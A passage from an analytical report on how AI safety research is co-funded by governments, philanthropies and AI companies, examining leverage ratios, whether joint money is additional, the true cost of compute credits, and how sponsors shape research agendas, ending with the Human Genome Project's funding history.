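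### Philanthropy and democratic choice

Foundation funding is a third way to keep company money out of the research, and it doesn't require a new law. NSF's program with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures took no money from an AI company. But Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropic support too unpredictable and too small to fund independent assessment of AI models. The money behind these foundations also often comes from the technology industry. Dustin Moskovitz of Good Ventures co-founded Facebook, and Eric Schmidt of Schmidt Sciences used to run Google.

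A further objection, which applies even to donors with no business interest, is that rich people can use public institutions to pursue priorities nobody voted for. Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in his 2018 book *Just Giving* that large foundations exercise power over public matters without answering to voters or customers, and that tax relief on donations makes the public share the cost. Abdalla and Abdalla raise a related worry about AI, citing a report that Schmidt took advice on which academic AI ethicists his private foundation should support. Taken literally, Benkler's demand for public funding would exclude foundations as well as companies.

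In the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, up to three dollars from other sources went to AI safety research for each dollar from Open Philanthropy. If the gift persuaded NSF to start the program, a private donor helped redirect public money that might have gone to another field. The gift changed much less if NSF would have funded the same research anyway, and NSF hasn't explained which happened.

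Defenders can reply that voters don't normally choose research topics either. Congress gives NSF a budget and broad purposes, and officials and scientists decide most of the rest. Congress also passed the law that lets NSF accept donations, and NSF could have refused this one. Reich himself defends foundations that try risky, long-term ideas that governments and companies neglect, and alignment was such an idea for years. This is a good argument for letting foundations fund alignment research themselves, but a weaker one for letting them influence a public agency's agenda, unless the agency explains publicly why it agrees with them.

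### Where the three views disagree about the facts

Much of the dispute between the three views depends on four questions that evidence can help to answer. People who accept all the facts could still disagree about how much to value independence.

- **Does a partner's money add to the total?** If NSF would have spent $20 million on fairness without Amazon, the country gained little from sharing its credibility. If the program would never have existed, Benkler's position has a cost in lost research.
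- **How much do sponsors influence the topics?** The defence of NSF's sole control over selection is weak if a sponsor can get most of what it wants before the call appears. People who favour shared choice see some of this influence as useful expertise, so they need to know whether sponsors also keep awkward subjects off the list.
- **Do sponsored researchers reach kinder conclusions?** Studies of drug, tobacco and food companies bear on this, but a sponsor in those industries often had more control over the research than Amazon did.
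- **Do the rules hold when a finding would cost the sponsor money?** A ban on interference is easy to obey while the results are harmless. Supporters of company funding need cases in which researchers published damaging results and kept their money, or at least their access.

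## Does joint funding add money, and does it last?

Open Philanthropy gave the National Science Foundation (NSF) $5 million for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a program for which NSF planned a budget of $20 million. If NSF paid the rest, it contributed $15 million. A funder's leverage ratio is its partners' money divided by its own, so Open Philanthropy's would be 3 and NSF's about 0.33.

A funding ratio of three to one only describes how two funders split the cost of research. The money added by their partnership is the difference between what they spent on safety research and what they would have spent on it without the partnership. The second amount has to be guessed, and most of the disagreement is over that guess.

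### One ratio, four answers

The calculation starts from the $20 million and subtracts whatever each funder would have spent on AI safety anyway.

Suppose the donor would otherwise have spent its $5 million on something unrelated, such as malaria nets. If NSF would have put its $15 million into AI safety regardless, the partnership added $5 million. If NSF would have spent that money on other computer science, the partnership added the full $20 million.

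If the donor would otherwise have granted its $5 million directly to safety researchers, both answers fall by $5 million. The partnership then added $15 million if NSF would have funded other computer science, and nothing if NSF would have funded safety anyway.

| Without the partnership | Donor spends $5 million outside AI safety | Donor grants $5 million directly to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| NSF spends $15 million on AI safety | $5 million added | Nothing added |
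| NSF spends $15 million on other computer science | $20 million added | $15 million added |

The donor's leverage ratio is three in every cell. The table also counts only AI safety research. Congress sets NSF's budget, so any money NSF moved into this program came out of something else. In the $20 million case, $15 million went to safety researchers instead of other computer scientists.

Open Philanthropy made the grant under its work on potential risks from advanced AI, so the money would otherwise most likely have gone to another AI safety grant, then or later. This is some evidence for the lower answers in the right-hand column.

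But a donor can have more money than its staff can give away. Coefficient Giving, the same funder under its new name, says in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that staff time is the main thing holding it back in 2026. If it already had that problem in 2023, the $5 million might have gone unspent for a while without NSF, which had program officers and reviewers ready to award it.

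NSF's $15 million probably came from money for computer science, since staff from three of its computing divisions ran the program. Without the program, some of that money might have funded similar work under another name, because most of the grant-holders came from control theory and formal methods, established fields that didn't depend on it. NSF did try to keep out relabelled work by refusing proposals that would make a system safer only as a side effect of making it more accurate, and those that applied existing machine-learning methods without addressing safety.

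If NSF would have spent a third of its share on AI safety anyway, and there was a four-in-five chance that the donor would have granted its money directly, the partnership added an expected $11 million (20 − 5 − 4). If NSF would have spent two thirds, the estimate drops to $6 million. Either would be a decent return on a $5 million gift, though well short of $20 million.

These sums use planned spending, which depended on the availability of funds. NSF slightly exceeded its plan in the first round. It also barred universities from offering their own money in their budgets, so the total at least doesn't include university funds that researchers had moved from elsewhere.

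### The Alignment Project's extra £12 million

The Alignment Project grew from over £15 million in July 2025 to over £27 million in February 2026, and OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the increase. The other £6.4 million or so came from some combination of Microsoft, Australia's AI safety institute, the smaller funders that joined at the same time and perhaps the existing partners. The UK AI Security Institute gave an amount only for OpenAI when it announced the six new partners.

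By the NSF's method, OpenAI's leverage ratio is about 3.8 (£21.4 million from other funders to £5.6 million of its own). This is higher than Open Philanthropy's ratio but even less meaningful, because the other funders had announced their first £15 million almost seven months before OpenAI joined and would presumably have spent it anyway.

OpenAI makes the more modest claim that its grant increased the number of vetted projects the fund could support. At an average of £450,000 a project, the £5.6 million grant would pay for about twelve. The claim is plausible because the institute had more good applications than money. It would be wrong if another funder, most obviously the British government, had put in less because OpenAI was contributing.

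The answer also depends on which research one counts. If the $7.5 million came out of the budget for OpenAI's own alignment researchers, the grant added no money to alignment research as a whole, but it moved money from the company's staff to outsiders. Someone who thinks independent work is scarcer than in-house work would count that as a gain.

The partners haven't published how much of the £27 million was public, so we can't check whether the government held back. OpenAI's share leaves at most £21.4 million, or 79%, for all the other funders, including Microsoft, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences. Canada's contribution of up to $1 million is the only public one with a stated amount. The ratio of private to public money could therefore vary widely, from 50p of private money per public pound if governments paid £18 million in total to £2 if they paid £9 million, for example.

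It is also unclear whether the total includes the computing credits, worth up to £5 million, that Amazon Web Services offered at the launch. Davidson, writing for the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, put the fund at over £15 million and said it would provide the credits "in addition". The UK government also listed them separately from grants. But Transformer described the £15 million as paying for grants, computing and venture capital, and the institute said in February that the £27 million supported computing as well as people.

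Davidson's wording is the most specific, so the credits were probably on top of the original £15 million, making the launch package worth up to £20 million at face value. If the credits were part of the £15 million, as little as £10 million was cash, and a team that needed to hire people had up to a third less to compete for than the headline figure.

### What a pound of credits costs

Companies usually announce credits at face value, meaning what the same service would cost a customer at list price. That price has to cover profit, sales staff and product development as well as running costs. A company that gives away an extra hour of computing pays mainly for electricity, wear on the machines and perhaps some technical support.

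Suppose a company charges £100 for model use that costs it £30 to supply. If the machines would otherwise have stood idle, a gift of £100 in credits costs the company £30. If it has more customers than machines, it also gives up a sale, and the cost is much closer to the price. Even then, a large customer with a discount might have paid only £70. The gift costs the company about its face value only if the company turned away somebody who would have paid the full list price.

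Credits can be worth more to the recipient than they cost the giver. If a laboratory receives £100 of credits for a service it would have spent £100 on anyway, it can spend that cash on salaries instead. If it would have spent only £40, it saves £40 in cash and can use the remaining £60 of credits for experiments it didn't think were worth paying for. Some of those experiments may turn out to be excellent, but £60 in cash would have been better because the laboratory could have chosen how to spend it.

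Announcements of credits also tend to state the amount as "up to" some figure. Unused credits cost the giver almost nothing, but the announced total includes them in full. If a company gives researchers access to a model it doesn't sell to the public, that access has no list price, so the company can value it at almost any amount.

Adding credits to cash gives a misleading leverage ratio. A government that wants to know how much its partners are giving up should count what the credits cost the company. If it wants to know how much research the funding can support, it should ask what the laboratory would have bought without the credits. Press releases are unlikely to include either figure, because only the company knows its costs and the laboratory has little reason to tell a donor that it didn't need the whole gift.

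### The AI Biosecurity Lab

The AI Biosecurity Lab involves the largest sum of any of these partnerships. In October 2026 the British government promised it £100 million, alongside up to £200 million in support from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Cabinet Office, OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, model access and technical support.

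At face value, the companies contribute up to two pounds for every pound from the government. The real ratio depends heavily on what the companies' support actually costs them.

| Assumed cost to the companies of each £1 of support | Total cost to the companies | Government's leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|
| £1.00 | £200 million | 2.0 |
| £0.50 | £100 million | 1.0 |
| £0.25 | £50 million | 0.5 |

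The last two rows are illustrations, but they are plausible. Anthropic's £100 million is a maximum that seems to cover access and staff time as well as credits, so its cost would depend partly on how the company prices its engineers' time.

EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) excluded the companies' contribution from its £621 million total for public money in the same package.

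The lab also needs enough people to use the credits. To use £200 million of credits in five years, a staff of 100 researchers would each have to use £400,000 worth a year. That is possible with AI agents running experiments around the clock. But the lab has to pay for those researchers, and any biologists and laboratory space they need, from the £100 million of public money or from donations. The Cabinet Office hopes to attract philanthropic money, and cash donations would probably help the lab more than the same amount in further credits.

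It is also unclear how much the lab can spend in a year. Stan noticed that the announcement gave no start date for the lab and no period over which the £100 million would be spent. It would be £25 million a year over four years, or £10 million a year over ten.

It is even harder to tell how much of this support is additional. OpenAI is giving access through its own program, Rosalind Biodefense, so a British biosecurity team might have obtained some of that access without a new institution. The government might also have spent the £100 million on biosecurity anyway. It allocated another £65 million to tracking dangerous pathogens and developing medical countermeasures, with no company contribution listed.

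The lab will study biological risks that AI makes worse, which is AI safety research on most definitions. But its first two tasks are to detect new biological threats early and to speed up vaccines and treatments. These are worthwhile uses of AI as a tool, so counting the whole £300 million as money for making AI safe would overstate the amount, even before discounting the credits.

Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI companies use, made a similar offer ten days earlier. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) reports that Nvidia will provide $50 million of computing a year for five years to British academic laboratories working on the safety of AI agents. This pledge at least has a timetable, but Nvidia can supply its own chips for less than a university would pay for them, so the gap between the pledge's face value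 and its cost to Nvidia may be especially wide.

### When one funder's money replaces another's

Economists say that public money "crowds out" private money if private funders give less because the government is paying. Public money can also "crowd in" private money by paying to train people or produce early results that make a field more attractive to other funders. Both can happen at once, as when a foundation stops paying for doctoral students because NSF now does, and uses the savings to start an institute that hires them when they graduate.

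It is hard to tell from field-wide totals whether joint funding adds money. Public and private spending on AI safety have both grown quickly, which looks like crowding in, where money from one source attracts money from another. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. (Transformer's much lower figure of about $12 million for 2024 covered only technical alignment and oversight projects.) Britain allocated another £120 million to its AI Security Institute in October 2026.

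Coefficient Giving attributes its growth to rapid progress in AI and the chance that transformative systems will arrive within a few years, not to governments. The British government has been watching the same progress. Two funders who react to the same news will raise their budgets at the same time even if neither pays attention to the other.

Coefficient Giving hopes to attract other donors. It expects a large amount of new philanthropic money and wants organisations to be large enough to use it well when it comes. This is a sensible reason to spend early, but the new donors may want to fund the same few organisations, in which case Coefficient Giving could end up paying for things they would have funded a year later.

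Matching is the usual way to make one funder's money depend on another's. In a true match, each side keeps its money if the other stays out. NSF and Amazon's fairness program looked like a true match because they promised equal amounts, up to $10 million each. Whether it worked like one depends on what each would have done alone. Amazon could have spent its share through the grant program it already ran, and NSF could have paid for a smaller fairness program by itself. If both would have done so, the match added very little.

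Open Philanthropy's published description of its $5 million grant to NSF mentions no matching condition. Without one, Open Philanthropy couldn't have used the grant to make NSF spend $15 million, though the two could have reached an understanding before announcing anything. The same applies to the Alignment Project, since OpenAI's announcement doesn't make its grant conditional on anyone else's.

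Funders sometimes ask applicants whether their research would happen without the grant. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page says its Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 a project, is for research that would not happen otherwise. Applicants have an obvious reason to say that nobody else would pay for their idea, and the institute can seldom check. It would be at least as useful to ask the partners in a joint program, who know their own budgets. A company could state whether its contribution replaced other safety spending, and a government could publish what it would have contributed alone. No partner in these programs seems to have done either.

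Even fully additional money may buy less research than it appears to. Coefficient Giving thinks there are more promising projects in AI safety and biosecurity than people to work on them. If so, some of each new grant pays for higher salaries to draw researchers from one safety project to another, and the amount of research rises by less than the spending. Grants that bring in people from other fields avoid this problem, which is a point in favour of NSF's program, which brings in control engineers, and the Alignment Project, which brings in economists and physicists.

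### How long the programs lasted

None of the three main grant programs has outlived its first set of commitments.

| Program | What the partners planned | Rounds held | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF and Amazon | Three years of funding | Three, with grants in 2020, 2021 and 2022 | NSF archived the program |
| NSF, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | Two fiscal years of funding | Two, with deadlines in 2023 and 2024 | NSF archived the program |
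| Alignment Project | A second round in summer 2026 | One, with grants in February 2026 | The institute thought a similar program unlikely in 2026 |

Neither of the two NSF partnerships persuaded its funders to continue, but each program ran for about as long as the partners had said it would, so it would be unfair to call them failures for ending. In the call for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, NSF limited researchers to two awards "through the life of this program", which it gave as fiscal years 2023 and 2024, so applicants knew from the start when it would end.

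The AI Security Institute and the UK government had both promised a second round of the Alignment Project. When the plan changed, the institute gave no reason and pointed researchers to other academic grant programs it expected to run.

One possible reason is that the first round used up the fund. According to the institute's website, that round awarded over £27 million, the entire sum the partners had announced. If so, somebody would have had to raise new money for a second round within a few months. A pooled fund has no budget of its own, so the host has to go back to each partner, and each partner can wait to see what the others do.

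A short program can still do lasting good, since its grants continue after the call for proposals closes, and some of NSF's run until 2027. But researchers plan over longer periods than funders do. A doctoral student needs four or five years of support. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems offered up to four, but the Alignment Project recommended no more than two. An economist who first tries alignment on a one-year grant will probably go back to economics unless there is another grant to apply for. More than 700 teams applied to the Alignment Project without success. In a regular program, many of them might have improved their ideas and applied again, learning what it funds as they did.

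The setup work for a partnership is also harder to justify for a short program. Before making any grants, funders have to negotiate terms, check the law, write a call for proposals and find reviewers. This work matters little when spread over ten rounds, but for a single round it might be easier for a funder to give the money away alone.

### A single donor by comparison

Coefficient Giving did that on a much larger scale in 2026, when it committed $160 million to Resolution, a new non-profit for alignment research. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was chief scientist of the AI Security Institute when it launched the Alignment Project. Resolution, formerly called Sequent, dates from June 2026 and announced the money in July, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026).

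Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the grant into a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. The base is about three times the Alignment Project's total funding, roughly $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used. The full grant is 32 times what Open Philanthropy gave NSF.

Resolution also got its grant quickly, with confirmation six weeks after its first conversation with the funder. Almost seven months passed between the launch of the Alignment Project and its first announced awards, and NSF aims to answer applicants within six months of a deadline. Coefficient Giving can move faster still. Twelve days after first discussing the idea, it approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

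The Resolution grant has a leverage ratio of zero because no partner contributed, yet it may have added far more money to AI safety than any of the joint programs. If staff time is what limits Coefficient Giving, the $160 million grant probably displaced little of its other safety giving, because one large grant takes fewer people to manage than dozens of small ones. The NSF partnership has a higher leverage ratio, but it could have added at most $20 million, and quite possibly much less.

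Governments can also spend large sums without partners. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into its own program on safeguarded AI, almost four times what the Alignment Project had at its launch.

The joint programs spent smaller sums on a wider variety of work. The Alignment Project funded 60 projects in eight countries, after outside experts had read the full proposals. Coefficient Giving gave its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, to one organisation, Resolution, on the judgement of a few grantmakers who had followed the subject for years. Resolution will pass on a small part of the money to other researchers. If rigorous alignment theory turns out to be the wrong approach, most of the grant will have been spent on it, whereas a fund with 60 projects can still produce useful results if 50 of them fail.

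The two kinds of funding may also compete for the same people. Resolution pays well above what universities and non-profits normally offer, and it wants to hire theorists, whom the Alignment Project was also trying to attract. A theorist who turns down a one-year grant for a well-paid job at Resolution may do better work there, with more colleagues and more computing power. But public programs will find it harder to keep experienced staff if a donor can start a better-funded alternative in six weeks.

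Money from a single donor isn't guaranteed to last either. Coefficient Giving's other large grants run for two or three years, about as long as NSF's partnerships lasted. They include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. Resolution has no other funder for now and hopes to raise money from several sources once it has results. It will eventually have to ask a group of funders for more, as the Alignment Project's host had to after its first round.

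## Who shapes the questions that get studied?

A sponsor can change what researchers study without reading any proposals, by helping to decide which subjects a call for proposals covers. This influence has long been studied in health research. In *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (2018), Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of how company money affects the choice of research topics. Nineteen examined research at one point in time and found that companies tend to favour questions about things they can sell. Seven used companies' internal documents, which revealed strategies for steering whole fields toward topics that supported the companies' legal and political positions. The other ten asked researchers about their experience, and the researchers generally knew that sponsors could affect their priorities.

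It is less clear how much private sponsors shape the questions when a public agency writes the call. Nobody has published internal documents from the AI programs, so outsiders have to work from the calls themselves. A call may match a sponsor's interests because the sponsor asked for the wording, because the agency chose the subject first and then looked for a partner who cared about it, or because both took the idea from the same researchers. The published text would look the same in each case. Comparing it with the sponsor's earlier work, and with calls that had no private sponsor, can suggest which explanation is more likely, but only drafts and letters could show which is right.

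### Amazon and "acceptance"

In the 2019 call, NSF promised that the projects it funded with Amazon would "enable broadened acceptance of AI systems". It repeated this goal several times, asking for AI that people would readily accept and deploy, and for methods that would ensure acceptance among groups that differ in age, gender, income and education.

The goal of broadening acceptance suited a company that sells AI, but it fit poorly with findings that an AI system should not be used. For example, a team might find that a court should stop using a risk score because nobody can make it fair. That would be valuable research on fairness, but the team would struggle to present it as broadening acceptance.

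But public agencies have their own reasons to write this way. NSF's standard examples of how research can benefit society include greater economic competitiveness and more partnerships between universities and industry. In 2026, the UK government also tied alignment research to AI adoption, but it was announcing company money at the time, so this is only weak evidence that governments would choose this wording on their own.

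NSF's 2023 call with Open Philanthropy is a better comparison, because the same part of NSF ran it and no company took part. NSF would consider that program successful if developers could explain why their systems were safe in unpredictable environments and support the explanation with rigorous evidence. It did not make public acceptance a goal, which is some evidence that Amazon's involvement mattered in 2019. But the two calls were four years apart and on different subjects, and trust had been part of the debate about fairness before Amazon joined. NSF traced the 2019 topic to a 2017 report by the US National Academies and Britain's Royal Society, which listed trust and fairness among the main social challenges for AI, and to a 2018 workshop led by the Computing Community Consortium.

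NSF also required a section on how applicants would test, pilot or deploy their ideas in real systems. Reviewers scored the section, and NSF returned any proposal that left it out. Amazon could use results of this kind sooner than it could use a theorem, but the rule also helped the field if it made researchers test their methods outside the laboratory.

Another requirement may have narrowed the research more. Each project needed "computational innovation", and NSF expected the lead researcher to have expertise in computer science. A legal scholar or sociologist could join a team but would have had trouble leading one. Abdalla and Abdalla's worry that researchers come to see fairness as purely mathematical applies here. But NSF's computer science directorate ran the program with its social science directorate, and would probably have wanted computer scientists in charge anyway.

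The list of suggested subjects is evidence that Amazon did not closely steer the call. NSF encouraged work on speech and logistics, which are close to Amazon's business, but also on computer vision, while Amazon was disputing research on its facial-recognition software. It also invited statistical methods for catching bias in systems already in use, and proofs that some definitions of fairness contradict each other, which would do little to help a company certify a product as fair. Amazon was also paying for fairness research through its own grants, so it had an interest in the subject whether or not it helped to write the call.

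### Open Philanthropy and unintended objectives

NSF's 2023 call listed behaviours that a safe system must avoid. These included ordinary faults, such as crashes and wrong predictions, and "silent failures", such as reporting high confidence in conditions the system has never encountered. The list also included "competently achieving unintended objectives", or working well toward the wrong goal, which is a central worry in alignment research.

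Open Philanthropy shared that worry. It had begun supporting work on misaligned language models in October 2021, and followed this with $463,693 over 18 months for projects led by the researcher Ethan Perez. NSF also invited work on interpretability, which involves inspecting a model's internal logic to find behaviour that outside tests would miss and was already a familiar subject in alignment.

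Most of the call, however, reads like conventional safety engineering. Every proposal needed separate sections on the system's components, the reasons for its safety goals, the conditions under which those goals would hold, and a plan to check them. NSF returned proposals that lacked any of these sections. It thought that safety might require interpretability only "in some instances", whereas a sponsor that cared mostly about advanced AI could have asked for much more.

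A public agency can seek this sort of rigour without prompting from a philanthropy. Britain's ARIA, for example, supports specialists in formal verification and category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, through its Safeguarded AI program, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. So NSF would probably have asked for mathematical evidence in its call even without Open Philanthropy. The phrase about unintended objectives is a more likely sign of Open Philanthropy's influence, though an NSF program officer who followed the alignment literature could also have written it.

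The exclusion of research on defending AI against adversaries could also look like the sponsor's preference, because Open Philanthropy was concerned about AI that goes wrong without an attacker. But NSF may simply have wanted to avoid funding the same research twice. It already had a computer security program, Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace, and in the Amazon call it had directed work on differential privacy (a way of protecting individuals' data) to that program.

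### The Alignment Project and its host

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has been unusually open about why its call for the Alignment Project covered some subjects in more detail than others, telling researchers that this mostly reflected what its own teams and collaborators had worked on. Many of the questions therefore concerned scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily check, and debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge.

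If that account is right, the host shaped the call more than the sponsors did. AISI also deliberately focused on areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* lists eleven areas, ordered roughly from theory to experiment. Cryptography, computational complexity and economic theory are near the top, while methods for adjusting trained models, which are closest to the daily work of an AI company, are near the bottom.

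Several areas match the fields of the program's advisers. Shafi Goldwasser is a cryptographer, Marcelo Mattar works on psychology and neuroscience, and Buck Shlegeris's Redwood Research is known for work on AI control, which aims to prevent harm even when a model is trying to cause it. In their statements for UK AISI, Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, another computer scientist, both praised approaches that seek provable guarantees. Advisers chosen for their expertise may therefore have affected the agenda more than the companies that paid, although AISI could equally have picked advisers to fit an agenda it already had.

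Companies still had some influence through their ideas. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* refers applicants who want more ideas to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood. Of the three, only Anthropic was a funder at the launch. AISI seems to have recommended the lists because they were useful, whoever wrote them. OpenAI and Microsoft joined only after AISI had published the topics, so their contributions can't explain the choice of topics in the first call.

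AISI's other grant programs show what it chose to fund without private partners. When it opened the Challenge Fund in March 2025, less than five months before the Alignment Project, it named no outside sponsor and asked for research on cyber-attacks, misuse, and people who try to get past a model's safeguards. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* describes an earlier program that supported 20 projects, with up to £200,000 each, on protecting infrastructure and other systems that society relies on.

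AISI's partners may therefore have drawn it from misuse toward misalignment, but a fund backed by the AI industry suggests otherwise. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, announced eleven grants worth more than $5 million from its AI Safety Fund, after calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists projects on detecting dangerous proteins and on monitors for AI agents that scheme against their users. Apart from the monitors, these subjects are closer to those of the Challenge Fund than to those of the Alignment Project. If companies had dictated the Alignment Project's topics, they might have included less complexity theory.

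### The multi-agent call and its three papers

The Cooperative AI Foundation credits three recent papers for the ideas behind the 2026 multi-agent call, each from one of the call's funders. Google DeepMind's *Distributional AGI Safety* considers how very capable AI might emerge from a network of weaker agents instead of a single powerful model. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* is about infrastructure that would let agents make secure contracts with each other. The foundation's own *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* covers collusion, conflict and other failures that appear only when agents interact.

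The call shows clear traces of all three. A funding notice from the Technion, an Israeli university, lists its four groups of topics. They include how abilities emerge and grow in networks of agents, which is close to Google DeepMind's concern. Another group covers identity, reputation and commitment between agents, which is close to ARIA's. The foundation's list of failures fits the groups on volatile networks and oversight. Only the first group, on building realistic test environments, has no obvious source in the papers, and research in all the other groups needs such environments.

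The funders clearly influenced the topics in this case. It is harder to tell how much Google DeepMind mattered, since ARIA and the foundation might well have written a similar call without it. ARIA is a public funder and already wanted to pay for part of the same agenda through its own Scaling Trust program. The partners also cite research on interacting agents from as early as 1986, decades before anyone sold AI agents as products.

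Google DeepMind's most distinctive contribution may have been the idea that advanced AI could arise from a large group of agents. The hypothesis is reasonable, but it also suits a company that sells models, because it shifts some attention from the safety of each company's model to the behaviour of a system that no single company controls. That interest doesn't make the idea wrong, and the foundation, which sells nothing, also thinks that making individual models safe is not enough.

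The partners excluded research that aims to advocate for a specific policy or law, probably because American law restricts lobbying by charities. A team could get funding to study why a market of AI agents becomes unstable, but not for a project built around the case for a law to restrict such markets.

### Which subjects won at NSF

If Open Philanthropy influenced the 2023 call, the awards should show how much. NSF published a one-paragraph summary of each of the eleven projects it chose that year. The count below places each project in one group, based on the main system or method in its title and summary.

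| Main subject | Projects | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, vehicles, power grids and other autonomous systems | 5 | Princeton; Virginia Tech and Berkeley; Illinois and South Carolina; Virginia; Nebraska and Augusta |
| Reinforcement learning with safety guarantees | 2 | Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State; Pennsylvania |
| Learning in unfamiliar conditions, with no single application | 2 | Wisconsin; Pennsylvania and Berkeley |
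| Generative AI | 2 | Harvard; UCLA and Illinois |

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for good results, and much of alignment research concerns systems trained this way. One could therefore count the two projects on reinforcement learning, and Wisconsin's work on detecting unfamiliar data, as following Open Philanthropy's interests. Adding the two on generative AI makes five of the eleven projects. On a stricter count, only the two on generative AI fit Open Philanthropy's work on language models. Either way, most of the projects were closer to what control engineers already did.

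In a second count, a project can fall under several themes. Six summaries in NSF's list mention rare, unfamiliar or uncertain conditions, and six titles or summaries mention guarantees, assurances or verification. NSF's compulsory sections favoured these subjects. Only two summaries, those for the generative AI projects, mention keeping AI to its intended behaviour or to human values. None mentions inspecting a model's internal logic, although NSF had explicitly invited such work.

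So a sponsor can get its concerns into a call for proposals and still find that the grants address few of them. The form of the proposal suited control engineers, and this probably mattered more than the list of failures. It is easier to specify that a car must keep two metres from a pedestrian than to define safe behaviour for a language model.

The summaries are short, so this evidence may miss projects whose full abstracts mention interpretability. Other people might also sort the borderline projects differently. More importantly, NSF hasn't published the rejected proposals, so it is impossible to tell whether researchers sent few proposals on language models or reviewers turned many down. The identifiable grants from 2024, on care robots, self-driving cars and systems facing extreme events, show the same pattern as those from 2023.

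### Which subjects won in the Alignment Project

A rougher count for the Alignment Project covers eight of its 60 projects, each described by AISI, a university or a partner. By main method, four use mathematics, statistics or learning theory, two use economics or game theory, one tests language models, and one is LawZero's design for a complete AI system. These eight can't represent all 60, because the sample is small and AISI picked three of them to show the program's range.

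Most of the eight are theoretical, as AISI's agenda would suggest. At Stanford, Ben Van Roy will build a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerous, misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. Another Stanford team, led by John Duchi, will study what data AI agents need in order to reflect people's honest preferences. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues will apply the economics of incentives to questions such as what an AI system should deliberately forget.

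These academics were mostly continuing in their own disciplines, as the control engineers had at NSF. Unlike NSF, AISI had set out to attract people from outside AI safety and had written questions for each discipline. The awards followed both the existing research community and AISI's plan, which was to bring in existing communities.

Some of the work would also be useful to the companies that paid. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are developing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. According to the UK AI Security Institute, they will also test whether a change to the design of language models makes training faster and improves performance. In 2023, NSF refused proposals that made systems safer only as a side effect of better performance. The Stanford project might still have qualified, because its main aim is predictability.

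Researchers can also take up a company's questions after winning a grant. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which credits the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving for funding, examines a way of shaping a model's behaviour before its final stage of training. Its references include posts on related work that OpenAI and Anthropic published in March and May 2026, after AISI had announced its grants. Both companies help fund the Alignment Project, but they may not have asked for this research. Academics often study the leading companies' methods because those methods will end up in widely used products, and testing them independently is a good use of a safety grant.

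### When a company helps set the topic

The Dutch program ROBUST, led from the University of Amsterdam, is designed to let companies influence which topics are studied. It supports research on trustworthy AI in 17 laboratories, where university researchers work with companies and other outside partners on problems in areas such as health, energy and logistics. The Dutch Research Council committed €25 million of the roughly €87 million budget, and companies, universities and other partners account for most of the rest.

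A partner in such a laboratory openly helps shape the research questions, which a sponsor of an NSF program might do in private. It can bring a problem from its own business, explain why existing methods fail and help turn the problem into a doctoral project. The researchers get data and a realistic setting from the start, whereas NSF had to ask applicants to Amazon's program to find real systems themselves. Outsiders can also see which company worked with which laboratory and take that into account when judging the choice of questions.

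This design has the same drawback that Fabbri and colleagues found in health research. A company will more readily join a project on making its system reliable than one on whether anybody should use the system. Reviewers can reject a weak project, but they can't easily add a question that no partner wanted to study. A research council that uses this design would need to reserve some money for projects without a company partner.

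## Can public and philanthropic funders run one program? The record of Wellcome, Gates and the NIH

Some of the largest joint research programs have had no company among their main funders. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has run several with the Wellcome Trust, a British health charity, or with the Gates Foundation. None of the three sells medicines, so they had no products to protect, but they still had to agree on which questions to study, who would pick the projects and whose rules would apply.

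### The Human Genome Project

NIH and the US Department of Energy started the Human Genome Project in 1990. They planned to spend about $200 million a year for 15 years on a complete reference sequence of human DNA. In the early 1990s an American entrepreneur, Frederick Bourke, approached two leading biologists, John Sulston in Britain and Robert Waterston in the United States, about sequencing the genome for a private firm. James Watson, the first director of NIH's part of the project, wanted the sequence to stay public, so he urged Wellcome to step in. From 1993, Wellcome paid for Sulston's work on human DNA at the Sanger Centre in England.

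*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) reports that NIH and Wellcome together paid for 90% of the Human Genome Project's human sequencing. They kept their money separate. NIH chose American laboratories through competitive grants, while Wellcome funded the Sanger Centre. They did not need a joint contract, but under this arrangement two centres could sequence the same stretch of DNA while nobody worked on another, and a centre could withhold its data to get ahead of rivals or file patents.

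In February 1996, Wellcome invited about 50 scientists and officials to a meeting in Bermuda, chosen as neutral ground. Sulston and Waterston proposed that every large centre put its raw sequence online daily, as they had done when sequencing a tiny worm. Many attendees disliked the idea. Maynard Olson, a geneticist who favoured open data, boycotted the meeting and later argued that a laboratory needs more than 24 hours to check that its machine is working. Craig Venter and Mark Adams, who ran a non-profit sequencing institute, thought daily release might suit a few big centres but not most others.

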